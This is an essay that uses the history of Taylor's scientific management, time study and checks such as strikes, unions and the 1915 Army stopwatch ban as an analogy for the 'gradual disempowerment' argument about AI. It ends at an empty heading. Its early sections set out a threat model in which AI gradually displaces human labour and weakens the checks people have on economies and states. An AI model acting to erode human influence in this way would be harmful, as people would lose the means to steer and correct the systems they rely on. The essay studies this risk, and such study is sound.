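# How earlier technologies of managerial control spread and were checked, as a guide to gradual disempowerment by AI

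## Managerial control and the gradual disempowerment argument

Managerial control is the power to set a worker's tasks, method and pace, to judge the result, and to reward or punish. Employers have always held some of it. Between about 1880 and 1950 they gained much more, chiefly through time study (timing the elements of a job, usually by stopwatch, to set a standard time for it) and the moving assembly line. Workers, unions and legislators resisted, and they limited some of the new powers but not others.

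This history is relevant to people who study the risks of AI because some of them expect gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps. This could happen without anyone seizing power. Firms, governments and individuals would hand over one task or decision at a time, usually for a sensible reason, until people had little say in how their societies run.

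### What a manager controls

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on management by software, follows the economist Richard Edwards (1979) in dividing control into three parts. Direction means specifying what the worker must do, in what order, by when and how accurately. Evaluation means reviewing the work, correcting mistakes and identifying the people who fall short. Discipline means punishing and rewarding workers to get them to go along with the other two.

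In the kind of machine shop that the engineer Frederick Taylor described in *Shop Management*, a planning office directs a man turning a steel forging on a lathe by sending him a card. The card lists the drawing and tools to use, where to start each cut, how deep to go, how many cuts to take, how fast to run the machine and how long the job should last. To evaluate his work, an inspector checks the finished piece, and clerks in the office receive a time ticket recording how long he took. If he is often late, or insolent, he meets the shop disciplinarian, who keeps "a complete record of each man's virtues and defects" and has a say in his wages. Taylor ran an early version of this system at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia in 1882–83, when he was foreman of its small machine shop, and did the disciplining himself.

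The parts of managerial control can be limited separately, so it matters which part a given limit affects. A union that wins a say over dismissals has limited discipline, but workers still receive their instruction cards from the planning office every morning.

### The argument of Kulveit and colleagues

The gradual disempowerment argument in its current form comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, though far from all of it, and that nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees they will keep doing so.

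Two things keep these systems aligned with human interests. People act deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worthwhile to work, and the customer has money because somebody needs the customer's work too. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of output. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs human police, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people is more important than deliberate action and harder to notice, "because we have never seen its absence".

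The next step is that AI removes the need. Earlier machines wove cloth, washed clothes or did arithmetic, and people moved into the work that the machines could not do. A calculator was no use without someone who knew which sum to work out. AI may take over that part as well, across nearly all mental work, and then there is no obvious place to move to. Several pressures push firms this way:

- A company that insists on close human oversight will tend to lose to one that doesn't.
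- A firm can copy software cheaply and run it around the clock, while a skilled employee takes years to train.
- Employers owe their workers minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, and owe nothing comparable to an AI system.
- Once people expect a job to disappear they stop training for it, which brings the day closer.

None of this requires AI to replace anyone all at once. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds that workers will probably compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI systems acting alone.

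Deliberate acts such as strikes, boycotts and votes then weaken too, and this step of the argument is the closest to labour history. A strike hurts an employer who cannot get the work done some other way. Kulveit and colleagues include strikes among the means by which people steer the economy, and they foresee "human labor and unions losing leverage because of the presence of AI alternatives". They say little more about this because they consider it fairly easy to see. Boycotts weaken once consumers have less money to withhold. Votes last longer, at least on paper, but a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

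Kulveit and colleagues give two further reasons why the process would be hard to stop. Where markets or governments already reward conduct that harms people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, because money buys political influence, which can be used to make more money. The obvious remedies can make this worse. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, that would solve poverty, but citizens who used to fund the state would now live on its payments, which would give it leverage over them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the process ends with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

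The idea has since reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), in which one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem". It also has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such gradual scenarios share the assumption that technical progress will be uninterrupted.

### Richer, and with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may grow richer through shares, government payments or a basic income, but their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. Elections continue and politicians still sign laws, but they rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich by the usual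 measures, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because supplying goods for humans is no longer profitable.

Relative disempowerment is the kind to watch for in the factory, and it is hard to detect because prosperity hides it. In the paper's simplified, illustrative model, wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers in that model would feel most secure shortly before they lost their bargaining position.

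People often delegate, though, without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly distinguishes ordinary delegation, in which people keep ways to change the objectives, the rules and the distribution of authority, from permanent disempowerment, which requires that they have lost their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. Formal authority can survive that loss, as when a board still approves plans that it has no practical ability to reject.

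American labour history contains something close to the relative case. White (2026), in *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism*, argues that the unions of the 1930s and 1940s largely conceded control of the workplace to managers and their machines in return for higher wages, benefits such as pensions and health care, and an end to persecution. White believes that this concession eventually destroyed the unions too, because it left members with little reason to care about them. Other labour scholars blame the courts, Congress or later amendments to the law, and White, who admires the radicals who refused the bargain, is not a neutral judge. The terms of the bargain are less open to dispute than the causes of the decline.

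### Why the factory is a useful case, and where it differs

Kulveit and colleagues call for, among other things, historical analysis of similar dynamics in past technological transitions. The factory is a suitable case because workers there lost control over decisions in small steps, and one of the men responsible described in writing how to do it.

Taylor wrote in *Shop Management* that, apart from timing jobs, the planning office did hardly anything that people in the shop were not already doing. These were mostly skilled mechanics, and the office took over the thinking part of their job. He advised managers to start with the improvements that affected the men least. In the early stages, each change should affect only one workman, and the next man's turn should come once the first had settled down. The men would get used to taking direction in minor matters, and then learn to accept instructions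 about speed. Taylor himself preferred to get five or six elements of his system running quietly before he told anyone the principle behind them, because the announcement always caused a row. After each gain, he advised putting in "a peg" to stop the shop from sliding back.

Taylor was promoting his own system, so his advice is better evidence of what he intended than of what happened in other people's shops. It still brings to mind the gradual disempowerment argument. The large difference is that Taylor had a plan, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that can happen without anyone planning it.

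The main difference between the two cases is that control in the factory passed to other human beings. Decision authority, meaning the power to put a decision into effect and not just advise on it, moved from the machinist to planners, foremen, managers and owners, so humanity as a whole lost none of it. The new holders of control also had weaknesses that their subordinates could use. They worried about profits and reputations, answered to courts, and could not run the factory by themselves. Taylor's scheme replaced one gang boss with eight specialised ones, and he admitted that these men needed superiors to "nerve and brace them up", since many of the workmen were their close friends. About two-thirds of the men he trained for such posts either left or proved unsatisfactory. An employer who can give the same orders through software avoids these problems, provided the software works as intended.

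The workers also kept some influence outside the workplace. A man who had lost all say over his lathe could still vote, and his employer's customers were largely people like him. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this influence could weaken at the same time as workers' influence inside the workplace.

If a limit on employers failed even while they needed their workers, it seems unlikely to do better once they don't. It is harder to draw lessons from a limit that succeeded, because it may have succeeded only thanks to that need. It may also have rested on something else, such as a contract or statute that binds an employer whether or not the people it protects are useful to him. The main difficulty is telling these cases apart. MIT's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work* summarizes research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who conclude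 that workers will need adequate political and bargaining power to get their share of the gains from AI, even if the technology creates new tasks for them. If that power came from being needed, the advice is sound, but workers may be unable to follow it once employers no longer need them.

### Six checks and three questions

A check is anything that limits managerial control or makes those who hold it take account of the people under it. Six checks recur in the history of managerial control from the 1880s onward.

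- Quitting. A worker who leaves costs the employer a replacement, and the time to train one.
- Restriction of output, the agreed or tacit holding back of effort, which Taylor called soldiering. Workers can keep it up for as long as the employer does not know how fast the job could go.
- Strikes. White puts the number in the United States between 1880 and 1920 at roughly 60,000, with more than 20 million workers taking part and over 1,000 deaths.
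- Reliance on human supervisors to carry out orders. Foremen, clerks and inspectors can drag their feet, warn their friends or refuse.
- Union contracts, which put limits on the employer in writing and give workers an arbitrator or a court to appeal to.
- Legislation. It can restrain employers or protect the people who resist them, and it can do the opposite. Between 1917 and 1921 almost half the American states made it a felony to advocate industrial change by sabotage, violence or other crimes.

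Three questions help to show whether a check of this kind could outlast the need for human work.

A check on managerial control can depend on whom the employer or the state needs, and that need is sometimes narrower than it looks. When Taylor left the Bethlehem Steel Company, about 95 per cent of the men working its roughing machines under his bonus system were former labourers. The company paid them more than labourers but less than skilled machinists. It still needed someone at every machine, but a machinist's threat to walk out presumably carried less weight. A statute depends instead on politicians needing votes, so it can hold even when the workers it covers are easy to replace.

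People can resist a change in the rules only if they notice it, and Taylor's preference for introducing changes quietly suggests that he understood this. Workers could at least see a man with a stopwatch. Kellogg and colleagues find that software can record far more about a worker than earlier methods did, and that workers often find it harder to see how it reaches its results.

A worker can quit in an afternoon, but legal checks take much longer. Taylor was using instruction cards at Midvale by 1883, and Congress did not require employers to bargain with unions until the Wagner Act of 1935. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI may spread considerably faster than regulators can adapt to it. If so, a check that takes fifty years could arrive after the people who wanted it had lost the means to demand it.

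## Taylor's system and its first adopters, 1880–1915

### The shop before the stopwatch

The workmen ran the Midvale machine shop when Taylor started there as a day labourer in 1878. According to Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, they had agreed on a pace for each job that held output to about a third of what he considered a good day's work. Newcomers learned the pace from the other men, who drove them out if they ignored it.

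They could do this because they knew the work better than anyone above them. Men learned a trade by watching and listening to each other, and hardly anyone wrote it down. Taylor reckoned that even after he became foreman, his men together knew ten times as much as he did. Managers had to judge a fair pace from their own fading experience, casual observation, and records of the fastest time anyone had done a job. The men therefore largely controlled what their employer could find out.

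The machinists had good reason to hide how much they could produce. Midvale paid by the piece, but nearly every employer had a figure in mind for what a man of a given class ought to earn in a day, and cut the rate per piece once a man earned much more than that. Suppose a man makes five pieces a day at 50 cents each and earns $2.50. If he works up to ten and the employer halves the rate, he does twice the work for the same money, and so does everyone who does the job after him. Rate cutting made it rational for the men to restrict output, and Taylor knew it. When friends in the shop asked him whether they would be better off turning out more, he told them that in their place he would fight it just as they were doing.

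Gentler pay schemes had a similar flaw. Under the premium plan of the engineers Henry Towne and Frederick Halsey, the employer set the standard time for a job at the quickest recorded so far, and paid a man who beat it a bonus of roughly a third of the wages saved. *Shop Management* gives the example of two men, Smart and Honest, who each earn 20 cents an hour and are given a new job that they could do in one hour. Smart deliberately takes four hours the first time, while Honest takes an hour and a half. When both later do it in an hour, Smart earns 40 cents and Honest about 23.

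Taylor first tried to raise output by force. As gang boss he spent about three years sacking men, lowering wages, cutting piece rates and training new hands who promised to work faster. The machinists put pressure on the new hands. They also broke their own machines and blamed Taylor for overdriving them, and he fined the machinists for the breakages. By Taylor's account he won, and output doubled on many machines, but he thought he won only because he was not a working man's son. Unlike an ordinary foreman, he could count on the owners to believe him over the machinists, and he did not live among the machinists, where neighbours would have stoned his children.

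Taylor decided that the real obstacle was the managers' ignorance of how long jobs should take, and got permission from Midvale's president, William Sellers, to spend money finding out. Sellers didn't expect much to come of it.

### The system, part by part

Time study came first. When a man loaded pig iron onto a railway car, the observer separately timed picking up the bar, walking on the level (per foot), walking up the plank, putting the bar down and walking back empty. The office could then add these times to get a time for the whole job. *Shop Management* acknowledges that the hardest part was deciding how much to allow for rest and unavoidable delays. So even a careful time study involved a good deal of judgement.

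The managers used these timings to build a standard method. Taylor recommended finding ten or fifteen men who were especially good at the job, preferably in different firms, recording their movements and tools, and combining the quickest of each into one series. Everyone then had to work that way until somebody found a better one. A workman could suggest an improvement, and Taylor thought he should get a cash premium if it proved better, but the workman couldn't just start using it at his own machine. The daily task consisted of the standard method, an amount of work and a time limit.

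The planning department set out each task at least a day ahead. Several specialists contributed to a single instruction card: one chose the cutting speed and tools, another the motions for mounting the piece in the machine, and a third worked out the timetable. In metal cutting, these specialists learned things no machinist knew. Taylor and his colleagues spent 26 years studying how twelve variables, such as the hardness of the steel and the depth of the cut, affected the best cutting speed. They recorded 30,000 to 50,000 experiments and put the results into a slide rule that gave an answer in under half a minute. Taylor claimed that a man with this slide rule, new to both the job and the machine, could work at least two and a half times as fast as a mechanic with ten or more years on that job. If he was even roughly right, machinists could no longer protect their pace by keeping quiet about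 what they knew.

Taylor called his eight specialised bosses functional foremen. In the shop, a gang boss now only prepared the work, a speed boss oversaw the cutting, an inspector checked quality and a repair boss looked after the machines. The other four worked from the planning room and handled the order of work, the instruction cards, time and cost records, and discipline. The system appealed partly because no post needed someone with rare abilities. Taylor could train a functional foreman in six to eighteen months, while an old-style boss took years to train.

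### The differential piece rate

The last element was a pay system that rewarded workers for completing the task. Taylor's 1895 paper to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which *Shop Management* quotes at length, gives figures for a steel forging that Midvale's machinists turned by the thousand. They had been making four or five a day at 50 cents each. Taylor timed each part of the job and concluded that a man could make ten a day. From 1884 the firm paid 35 cents apiece to a man who turned ten in a day, and only 25 cents apiece if he turned fewer.

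| | Ordinary piece work | Differential rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forgings per day | 5 | 10 |
| Pay per forging | $0.50 | $0.35 |
| Man's daily wage | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| Cost of running the lathe for a day | $3.37 | $3.37 |
| Total cost per forging | $1.17 | $0.69 |

A man earned $2.25 for turning nine forgings in a day and $3.50 for turning ten, so the tenth was worth $1.25. If he kept to the old pace of five, he earned $1.25 for the day, half his former pay, so slowing down now cost him money even if no foreman intervened.

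Output doubled and wages rose by 40 per cent. More than two-thirds of the saving on each forging came from spreading the cost of the lathe over twice as many pieces, so the firm could raise daily wages and still gain substantially. Taylor thought employers who cut rates were short-sighted, and these figures lend his view some support.

But the men had only the firm's word that the rate would last. In the depression of 1893 Midvale reduced wages throughout the works, and on this job, "through some error", it replaced the two rates with a flat 25 cents. Output dropped at once to between six and eight a day and stayed there for several years. Taylor presented this as proof of how well the differential rate had worked. It looks at least as much like ordinary restriction of output, since a man now had to turn ten forgings to earn the $2.50 he had once earned for five. Taylor's accounts also conflict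 on the dates. In his 1895 paper he wrote that the men were still turning ten a day "to the present time", but he later said they had stopped in 1893.

### The pig-iron story

Taylor's most famous example comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company, where he worked as a consultant from 1898 to 1901. A gang of about 75 men was loading 80,000 tons of pig iron onto railway cars in 92-pound bars. As Taylor tells it, each man loaded about 12.5 tons a day for $1.15. Taylor calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48. He picked a man he called Schmidt, offered him $1.85 a day, and had a supervisor with a watch tell him when to lift, when to walk and when to sit down. By half past five Schmidt had loaded 47.5 tons, and he kept up this pace for three years.

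Schmidt did 3.8 times as much work for about 1.6 times the pay, so the labour cost per ton fell from 9.2 cents ($1.15 for 12.5 tons) to 3.9 cents ($1.85 for 47.5 tons). At the old rate per ton he would have earned $4.37 a day. The work meant carrying 1,156 bars a day and walking about eight miles loaded and eight miles back. Taylor said the enforced rests made this possible, because a man could be under a 92-pound load for only about 43 per cent of the day without wearing himself out.

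The historian Daniel Nelson calls the tale of Schmidt "largely apocryphal" in *A Mental Revolution* (1992), and Wrege and Hodgetts concluded from primary sources that it was erroneous in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* (2000). Schmidt was based on a real man, Henry Noll. ExplorePAHistory's *Henry Noll (1871-1925)* describes him as a labourer who could read and write and belonged to the volunteer fire department, whereas Taylor described Schmidt as being as stupid as an ox. Noll apparently did load 45 tons in a day, for $1.70. The science is the weakest part of the story. Taylor's team timed a picked squad that worked flat out for 14 minutes to fill one car, calculated that this pace came to 75 tons a day, and then deducted 40 per cent for rest and delays, without explaining that percentage, to reach 45 tons. Most of the others who tried to load that much, an assistant wrote,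 "break down after two or three days".

Taylor's own books show some of the trouble. He admitted that only about one man in eight in the gang could do the work, though he said the company found other jobs for almost all the rest. His earlier account in *Shop Management* was less harmonious. Others persuaded or intimidated the new men who started on piece work into giving it up, one after another, and the opposition lasted about two months.

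The origin of the 40 per cent figure was shaky enough that a union could reasonably have bargained over it, but Taylor used measurement to take the pace of work out of negotiation. He wrote that the extra pay needed to get a man's best effort was a fact of human nature and not something for trade unions to vote on, and he boasted that his Bethlehem men never bargained over rates.

Some workers who kept their jobs did well out of the system. At a Massachusetts factory where about 120 women inspected steel balls for bicycles, Taylor's associates timed the work, seated the women too far apart to talk and measured each one's output every hour. By Taylor's figures, 35 women came to do the work of the original 120, and more accurately, though he said little about what happened to the other 85. For those who stayed, the working day fell from ten and a half hours to eight and a half, and weekly pay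 rose from $3.50–$4.50 to $6.50–$9.00.

### Who adopted it

Taylor's ideas spread first among engineers, who took the parts they liked. Thirteen engineers discussed his 1895 paper at length, but only two mentioned time study, which he considered the main point, and they did so briefly, while the rest discussed the pay scheme.

Consultants installed the system in factories. Taylor insisted that a firm needed an expert to do this, and after he gave up paid work in 1901 his followers did it. They included Henry Gantt and Carl Barth, as well as Frank Gilbreth and Harrington Emerson until Taylor came to distrust them.

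The general public heard of Taylor's system through a dispute over railroad freight rates. In 1910 the eastern railroads wanted to raise them, and the lawyer Louis Brandeis used testimony from Taylor's followers to argue before the federal regulator that the railroads should improve their management instead. *Letter to the Editor*, a note on how Taylor's 1911 book came to be written, dates Brandeis's use of the phrase "scientific management" to 21 November. By December the term was popular and magazine editors were asking Taylor for information. The book followed within months and set off what contemporaries called an efficiency craze.

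Far fewer factories adopted the whole system than the publicity suggests. Nelson counts nearly 200 American businesses where Taylor's associates introduced scientific management between 1901 and 1915, including 181 factories. (The total is approximate, because he also says factories made up 80 per cent of it, which doesn't quite match.) About a third of the factories made goods in large volumes for mass markets. Most were either plants that moved a lot of material between work stations, such as textile mills and railway repair shops, or firms, mostly small, whose owners already favoured reform.

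Inside these factories the consultants spent most of their time on machines, tools, schedules, the routing of materials and cost records. In a third of the factories, around 60, their work caused so much controversy that nobody carried out time studies. Nelson doesn't break down who objected, but foremen and production workers both had reasons to. The opposition was more successful than most later checks.

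Nelson also judges that at least half the employees were "essentially onlookers". They may have had different tools or shorter waits for materials, but they did their jobs as before. Nobody surveyed the employees, so this seems to be an inference from what the consultants worked on, though a reasonable one. Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, had already concluded that practice in these firms bore "only a superficial resemblance" to the system as Taylor described it.

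### Why employers took the stopwatch and left the rest

Taylor's own clients often adopted his scheduling methods but not his stopwatch time studies. Other firms more often did the reverse, since anyone could buy a stopwatch.

The full system was slow and expensive to install. Taylor warned that this took two to three years even in a simple business, and sometimes five. Two trained men had spent two years timing the yard work at Bethlehem. Nelson (1995) points out in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940* that few consultants could ask a client to wait so long, so they promised quick savings. A firm's existing machinery also limited what consultants could rearrange, and few firms accepted functional foremen. The chemical company Du Pont set up an Efficiency Division in 1911 after its general manager read Taylor's book. It disbanded the division in 1914, after functional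 supervision in the dynamite-mixing department had apparently caused several serious accidents.

Time study on its own, by contrast, brought immediate benefits. An employer learned from it how much faster his employees could work, which they had been hiding from him. Many machine-shop owners combined time study with incentive pay to raise output and to draw their men away from the machinists' union.

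The Firestone Tire & Rubber Company shows how little of Taylor's method an employer needed to cut piece rates. Nelson describes how, in early 1913, managers there wanted to know why their tire workers were earning so much. They assigned the question to Robert Holmes, an employee with no experience of time study and no connection with Taylor's circle. He timed the workers with a stopwatch for one day and reported that the piece rates were too high. The managers cut the rates, and the workers went on strike. It was the industry's most serious labour conflict before the 1930s.

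Taylor would have disowned this, since he warned that his techniques could end in disaster if managers used them without the right philosophy. He claimed that in almost thirty years nobody working under the true system had gone on strike. But he relied on employers' good sense to prevent cuts in pay rates, and workers had no way to enforce this safeguard. Some of the 181 factories also used time study to cut rates. Fear of such a cut set off the strike at Watertown Arsenal, a government weapons plant, and similar grievances apparently led to strikes at the Joseph & Feiss clothing company and at three American Locomotive plants.

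### Did it strip workers of skill?

In 1974 the radical critic Harry Braverman argued that Taylorism stripped workers of their skill by separating the planning of work from its execution. Much in Taylor's writings supports this argument. He wanted managers to collect the traditional knowledge of the trades and turn it into rules. In *Shop Management* he wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop," and that the full benefits would come only when cheaper men "of smaller calibre" ran almost all the machines.

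The idea that Taylor's system deskilled workers was already current in Gilbreth's day, and he mocked it by asking whether a surgeon was a deskilled general practitioner. The comparison is poor because a surgeon learns standard methods but still decides how to treat each patient, while a machinist with an instruction card has had most of those decisions made for him.

Nelson offers a stronger reply, that Braverman and his followers relied on Taylor's writings and paid little attention to what happened in the factories. In the firms that left records, scientific management did not change the level of skill needed in production. Very few employers tried to replace skilled men's expertise with a management system, and only a small minority of plants used individual instruction cards. Earnings rose in most cases. Most of the jobs that disappeared belonged to unskilled labourers, whom better scheduling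 and materials-handling machinery made unnecessary.

Nelson's evidence is better than Braverman's on what happened in these factories before 1915, but it comes from firms that kept records, many of them run by unusually reform-minded owners. It also can't settle what happened to skill in later decades, when other employers had absorbed parts of the system. If Taylor's account is accurate, there was also at least one large exception, the Bethlehem machine shop, where former labourers ran the roughing machines and about a quarter of the finishing machines working on bonus. Braverman does establish what Taylor wanted, and that a determined enough employer could use the system to achieve it.

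Nelson does find that individual workers lost discretion, especially where managers used time studies to schedule production or set piece rates, and even more where they used instruction cards. The argument about skill can hide this loss, because a machinist could be as skilled as ever and have no say in how fast he worked or in what order. Discretion matters more than skill for managerial control, and Nelson and Braverman agree more about discretion than they seem to.

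### The foremen

Supervisors lost the most authority. Nelson describes how the foreman in a nineteenth-century factory organised materials and labour, directed the machines, recorded costs, and hired and fired. Under scientific management, much of this power went to higher managers and their office staff. This shift was among the most consistent effects in the factories Nelson studied, and central scheduling was enough to cause it, even without stopwatch studies.

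Taylor had expected resistance. He found workmen fairly easy to win over, given time and a good example, but foremen and superintendents rarely saw any reason to change methods that had worked for them. They were forceful men used to giving orders, and *Shop Management* admits that their opposition was "generally effective". This may help explain why so few firms installed the eight functional foremen.

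It was less effective against the planning office. Most foremen kept their posts, but the orders they gave were increasingly drawn up by other people. Workers benefited because fewer decisions depended on a foreman's likes and dislikes, but they also lost the chance to settle matters with a man on the shop floor who knew them and could grant their requests. By 1920, firms that followed the newer version of scientific management, which included personnel work, had moved hiring, firing and training into a separate department.

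## The Watertown strike and the stopwatch ban, 1911–1949

The strike that did most to limit time study took place in a plant owned by the United States Army. Watertown Arsenal, near Boston, employed about 400 men, who mainly built carriages for coastal guns. General William Crozier, the head of the Army's weapons production, admired Taylor's methods and ordered the arsenal to try them. The men had an eight-hour day, paid leave and generous disability pay, and Crozier thought they would be too afraid of losing their jobs to strike.

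### In the foundry

Taylor's associates first spent two years training the managers, rearranging the shops and buying better tools. Then Taylor sent Dwight Merrick, a time-study specialist he had trained himself. The men in the machine shop let Merrick time them without protest, and he moved on to the foundry.

Westlander (2020), in *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar*, describes what happened next, relying largely on Robert Kanigel's biography of Taylor. Merrick began with a moulder called Hendry, who had twenty years' experience and was making a small casting. Hendry complained that he couldn't do his job properly with a man standing over him holding a watch. Merrick decided the job should take 24 minutes. At that pace Hendry would earn a bonus of a third of his day's pay, and at 40 minutes he would earn none. (The figures fit a plan that paid a man for half the time he saved.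 Saving 16 minutes out of 40 would earn him 8 minutes' extra pay, which is a third of 24.) Hendry said that even 40 minutes was too short. A manager offered him 50, the time he had been taking before Merrick arrived.

By then another moulder had secretly timed Hendry and got 44 minutes, nearly twice Merrick's figure. The figures may have differed because Merrick presumably wanted to know how fast the job could go without wasted movements, while Hendry's workmate wanted to know how long it took. But Merrick had never been a moulder, so the men saw no reason to take his word. One of them, also very experienced, accused Merrick of making false claims and refused to be timed.

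Twenty-four moulders wrote to the head of the arsenal, calling the stopwatch "humiliating to us" and "un-American in principle" and asking him to stop its use at once. The next day the man who had refused quarrelled with Merrick and lost his job, and the other moulders walked out with him.

When the strike committee came to the gates the following day, guards escorted its members to the commander's office and soldiers stood outside. The managers would not let the strikers go to their lockers, and packed their work clothes into boxes and threw the boxes into the yard. One moulder later said, "There were no exconvicts among the men that I know of."

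The strike lasted less than a week and was not violent. The men said they disliked the way Merrick allowed for rest, and that his times ignored dangerous steps where a moulder had to slow down. They disliked being watched most of all. "Every time I turn I find a man with a watch watching me," one of them said. Nelson attributes the strike to fear of rate cutting. The moulders were on day wages, so they had no piece rate to cut, and their letter did not mention money. But a man who had been taking 50 minutes over a job could guess that a standard time of 24 minutes would eventually mean more work for the same pay.

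Nelson also dates the strike to 1912, while most accounts give August 1911. The earlier date must be right, because the congressional committee that investigated the strike wrote to Taylor that it would begin work at the arsenal on 4 October 1911. Hugh Aitken's history of the arsenal, *Scientific Management in Action*, is the standard account, and the IWW bookseller's description of it also gives 1911.

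### Taylor before the committee

The moulders had struck without telling their union in Boston. It found out quickly, because the *Boston Globe* reported the strike by the second day and the editor of the union's journal visited the arsenal that week. The union wrote to its congressmen and to the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the national federation of craft unions. Its president advised the moulders to stay at work, record what happened next and prepare evidence for Congress.

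Other unions were already campaigning against Taylor's system. To avoid provoking them further, he had privately circulated an essay proposing it for Army and Navy workshops. The machinists' union was particularly aggrieved because private employers were using time study to draw its members away. By 1910, Nelson writes, the machinists and the AFL were both "implacable enemies" of scientific management. The government was divided. According to Invention & Technology's *Automating The Worker*, President Taft supported both the Army's introduction of the system into its arsenals and the Navy's decision to keep it out of the navy yards.

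The House of Representatives appointed a special committee of three. Its chairman, William B. Wilson, had started work as a coal miner and risen through his union to Congress, and he later became Secretary of Labor. The committee spent three days at Watertown, where it asked the foremen how well they understood the methods they were applying and got embarrassing answers. It then heard more than forty witnesses, including machinists, blacksmiths and metal polishers. Taylor offered to entertain the members at his home and show them two factories that used his system. He was confident, and wrote that the labour leaders who had appeared so far had "been tamed in quite a wonderful way".

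Taylor told the committee in January 1912 that scientific management was "a complete mental revolution", not the stopwatch, the bonus or any other device. Workers and managers would stop arguing over how to divide the gains and work together to make them larger. Wilson asked who would lose out in the meantime. Taylor conceded that firms would need fewer workers, but said many of the others would become teachers and guides, wages would rise by 30 to 100 per cent, and lower prices would eventually create more work.

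Wilson then asked how a worker could protect himself against the managers. Taylor answered that the worker could refuse to work at the pace they set, and added that under his system "the workmen and the management are the best of friends". Wilson objected that the managers held the power, so a worker's refusal counted only as far as they let it. Taylor replied that a worker who suffered an injustice need only protest and the managers would look into it carefully, and that if they abused the system, it was no longer scientific management.

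This was a poor answer because it let Taylor disown any factory where the system went wrong, which made the system impossible to criticise. And the moulder at Watertown had protected himself much as Taylor recommended, by refusing, and had lost his job for it. Taylor said only that he calculated the allowance for rest and delays, the weakest part of the pig-iron experiment, "through a very careful study".

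Labour leaders heckled him during the hearings, and he lost his temper so badly that the angriest exchanges do not appear in the record. The committee reported that parts of the system were useful but that the system gave managers too much power. It did not recommend a law.

### The clause in the Army's budget

The unions got their law three years later. Columbia University's *Labor History Time Line for the Brooklyn Navy Yard* shows that they had better access to Congress by then. Between 1901 and 1910, presidents had issued orders forbidding federal employees to lobby. An act of 1912 let these employees join unions openly and petition Congress, though they could not belong to an organisation that claimed the right to strike against the government. Lobbying became their main tactic, and it suited the arsenal workers because Congress funded the arsenals.

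Congress put the ban in *An Act Making appropriations for the support of the Army* (1915). The act prohibited using its funds to pay any "officer, manager, superintendent, foreman, or other person" in charge of a government employee's work while that supervisor was making a time study of the employee "with a stop watch or other time-measuring device". The ban also applied to a supervisor who had someone else make the study, so an officer could not avoid it by bringing in a specialist like Merrick. The same clause stopped the Army from paying bonuses on top of regular wages, except for useful suggestions.

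Congress banned timing a job "between the starting and completion thereof", so a clerk could probably still record when a man started and finished it. The ban also left alone the planning office, the instruction card, the standard tools and the central schedule. Columbia University's timeline is therefore too broad when it describes the ban as outlawing scientific management in navy yards and arsenals. *Aitken Response* (Unger, 2005), a student's essay on Aitken's book, notes that the reorganised machine shop at Watertown tracked every piece of work with job cards and route sheets, and that these caused much less argument than the bonuses and work rates.

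Within those limits, the ban was a well-designed check. A supervisor who broke the rule risked his own salary. Workers could enforce it themselves, since a man holding a stopwatch is easy to see and report. The Army needed money from Congress every year, so the unions' allies could attach the ban to a bill that was bound to pass. An arsenal also had no competitor that could undercut it by timing workers. The ban protected a moulder even if the Army could easily replace him. But it depended on unions having enough political influence to keep getting the clause passed, because it covered only the money in that one act. Congress put almost the same words into a 1916 act on the Navy's plants, and Invention & Technology describes the clause as a routine addition from then on.

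The Navy shows how much room the ban left for other kinds of managerial control. In February 1917, just before the United States entered the First World War, the navy yards received orders to speed up work. In the early 1920s the civil service brought in a new system of efficiency ratings, which managers alone decided and which affected pay rises, promotions and layoffs. During the 1930s, according to Columbia University, workers and their unions accused the yards of manipulating these ratings to justify laying people off. The supervisors had no stopwatches, but they could still judge a man on paper, and he had less chance of seeing how they did it. (Laws on software supervisors have had to deal with this problem of drafting too.)

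The ban's end is less well documented than its beginning. The ban was a clause in a yearly spending act, so Congress could end it without a repeal by leaving the clause out. In May 1949 John Fogarty of Rhode Island introduced *H. R. 4839* (1949) in the U.S. House of Representatives, a bill to stop the Navy from hiring outside firms to time its employees' jobs with a stopwatch. The bill would also have forbidden bonuses for Navy employees, except for suggestions. The old clause had already forbidden these bonuses, so Fogarty would have had little reason to forbid them again if he had expected Congress to keep renewing the clause. The ban was therefore probably lapsing, or had just lapsed, after more than thirty years.

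### Why it stopped at the arsenal gates

The clause protected only federal employees. A private company could sell guns to the Army and still time every man who made them. This was a serious limit, because most time study took place in private factories like Firestone's.

Congress could not easily have extended the ban to private employers. It controlled the arsenals through their budgets but had no such control over private businesses such as tire factories. Courts at the time also tended to strike down laws that interfered with private employers' terms of work. Workers in private factories had to rely on what they could win from their employers, and many had no union.

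### The Hoxie inquiry

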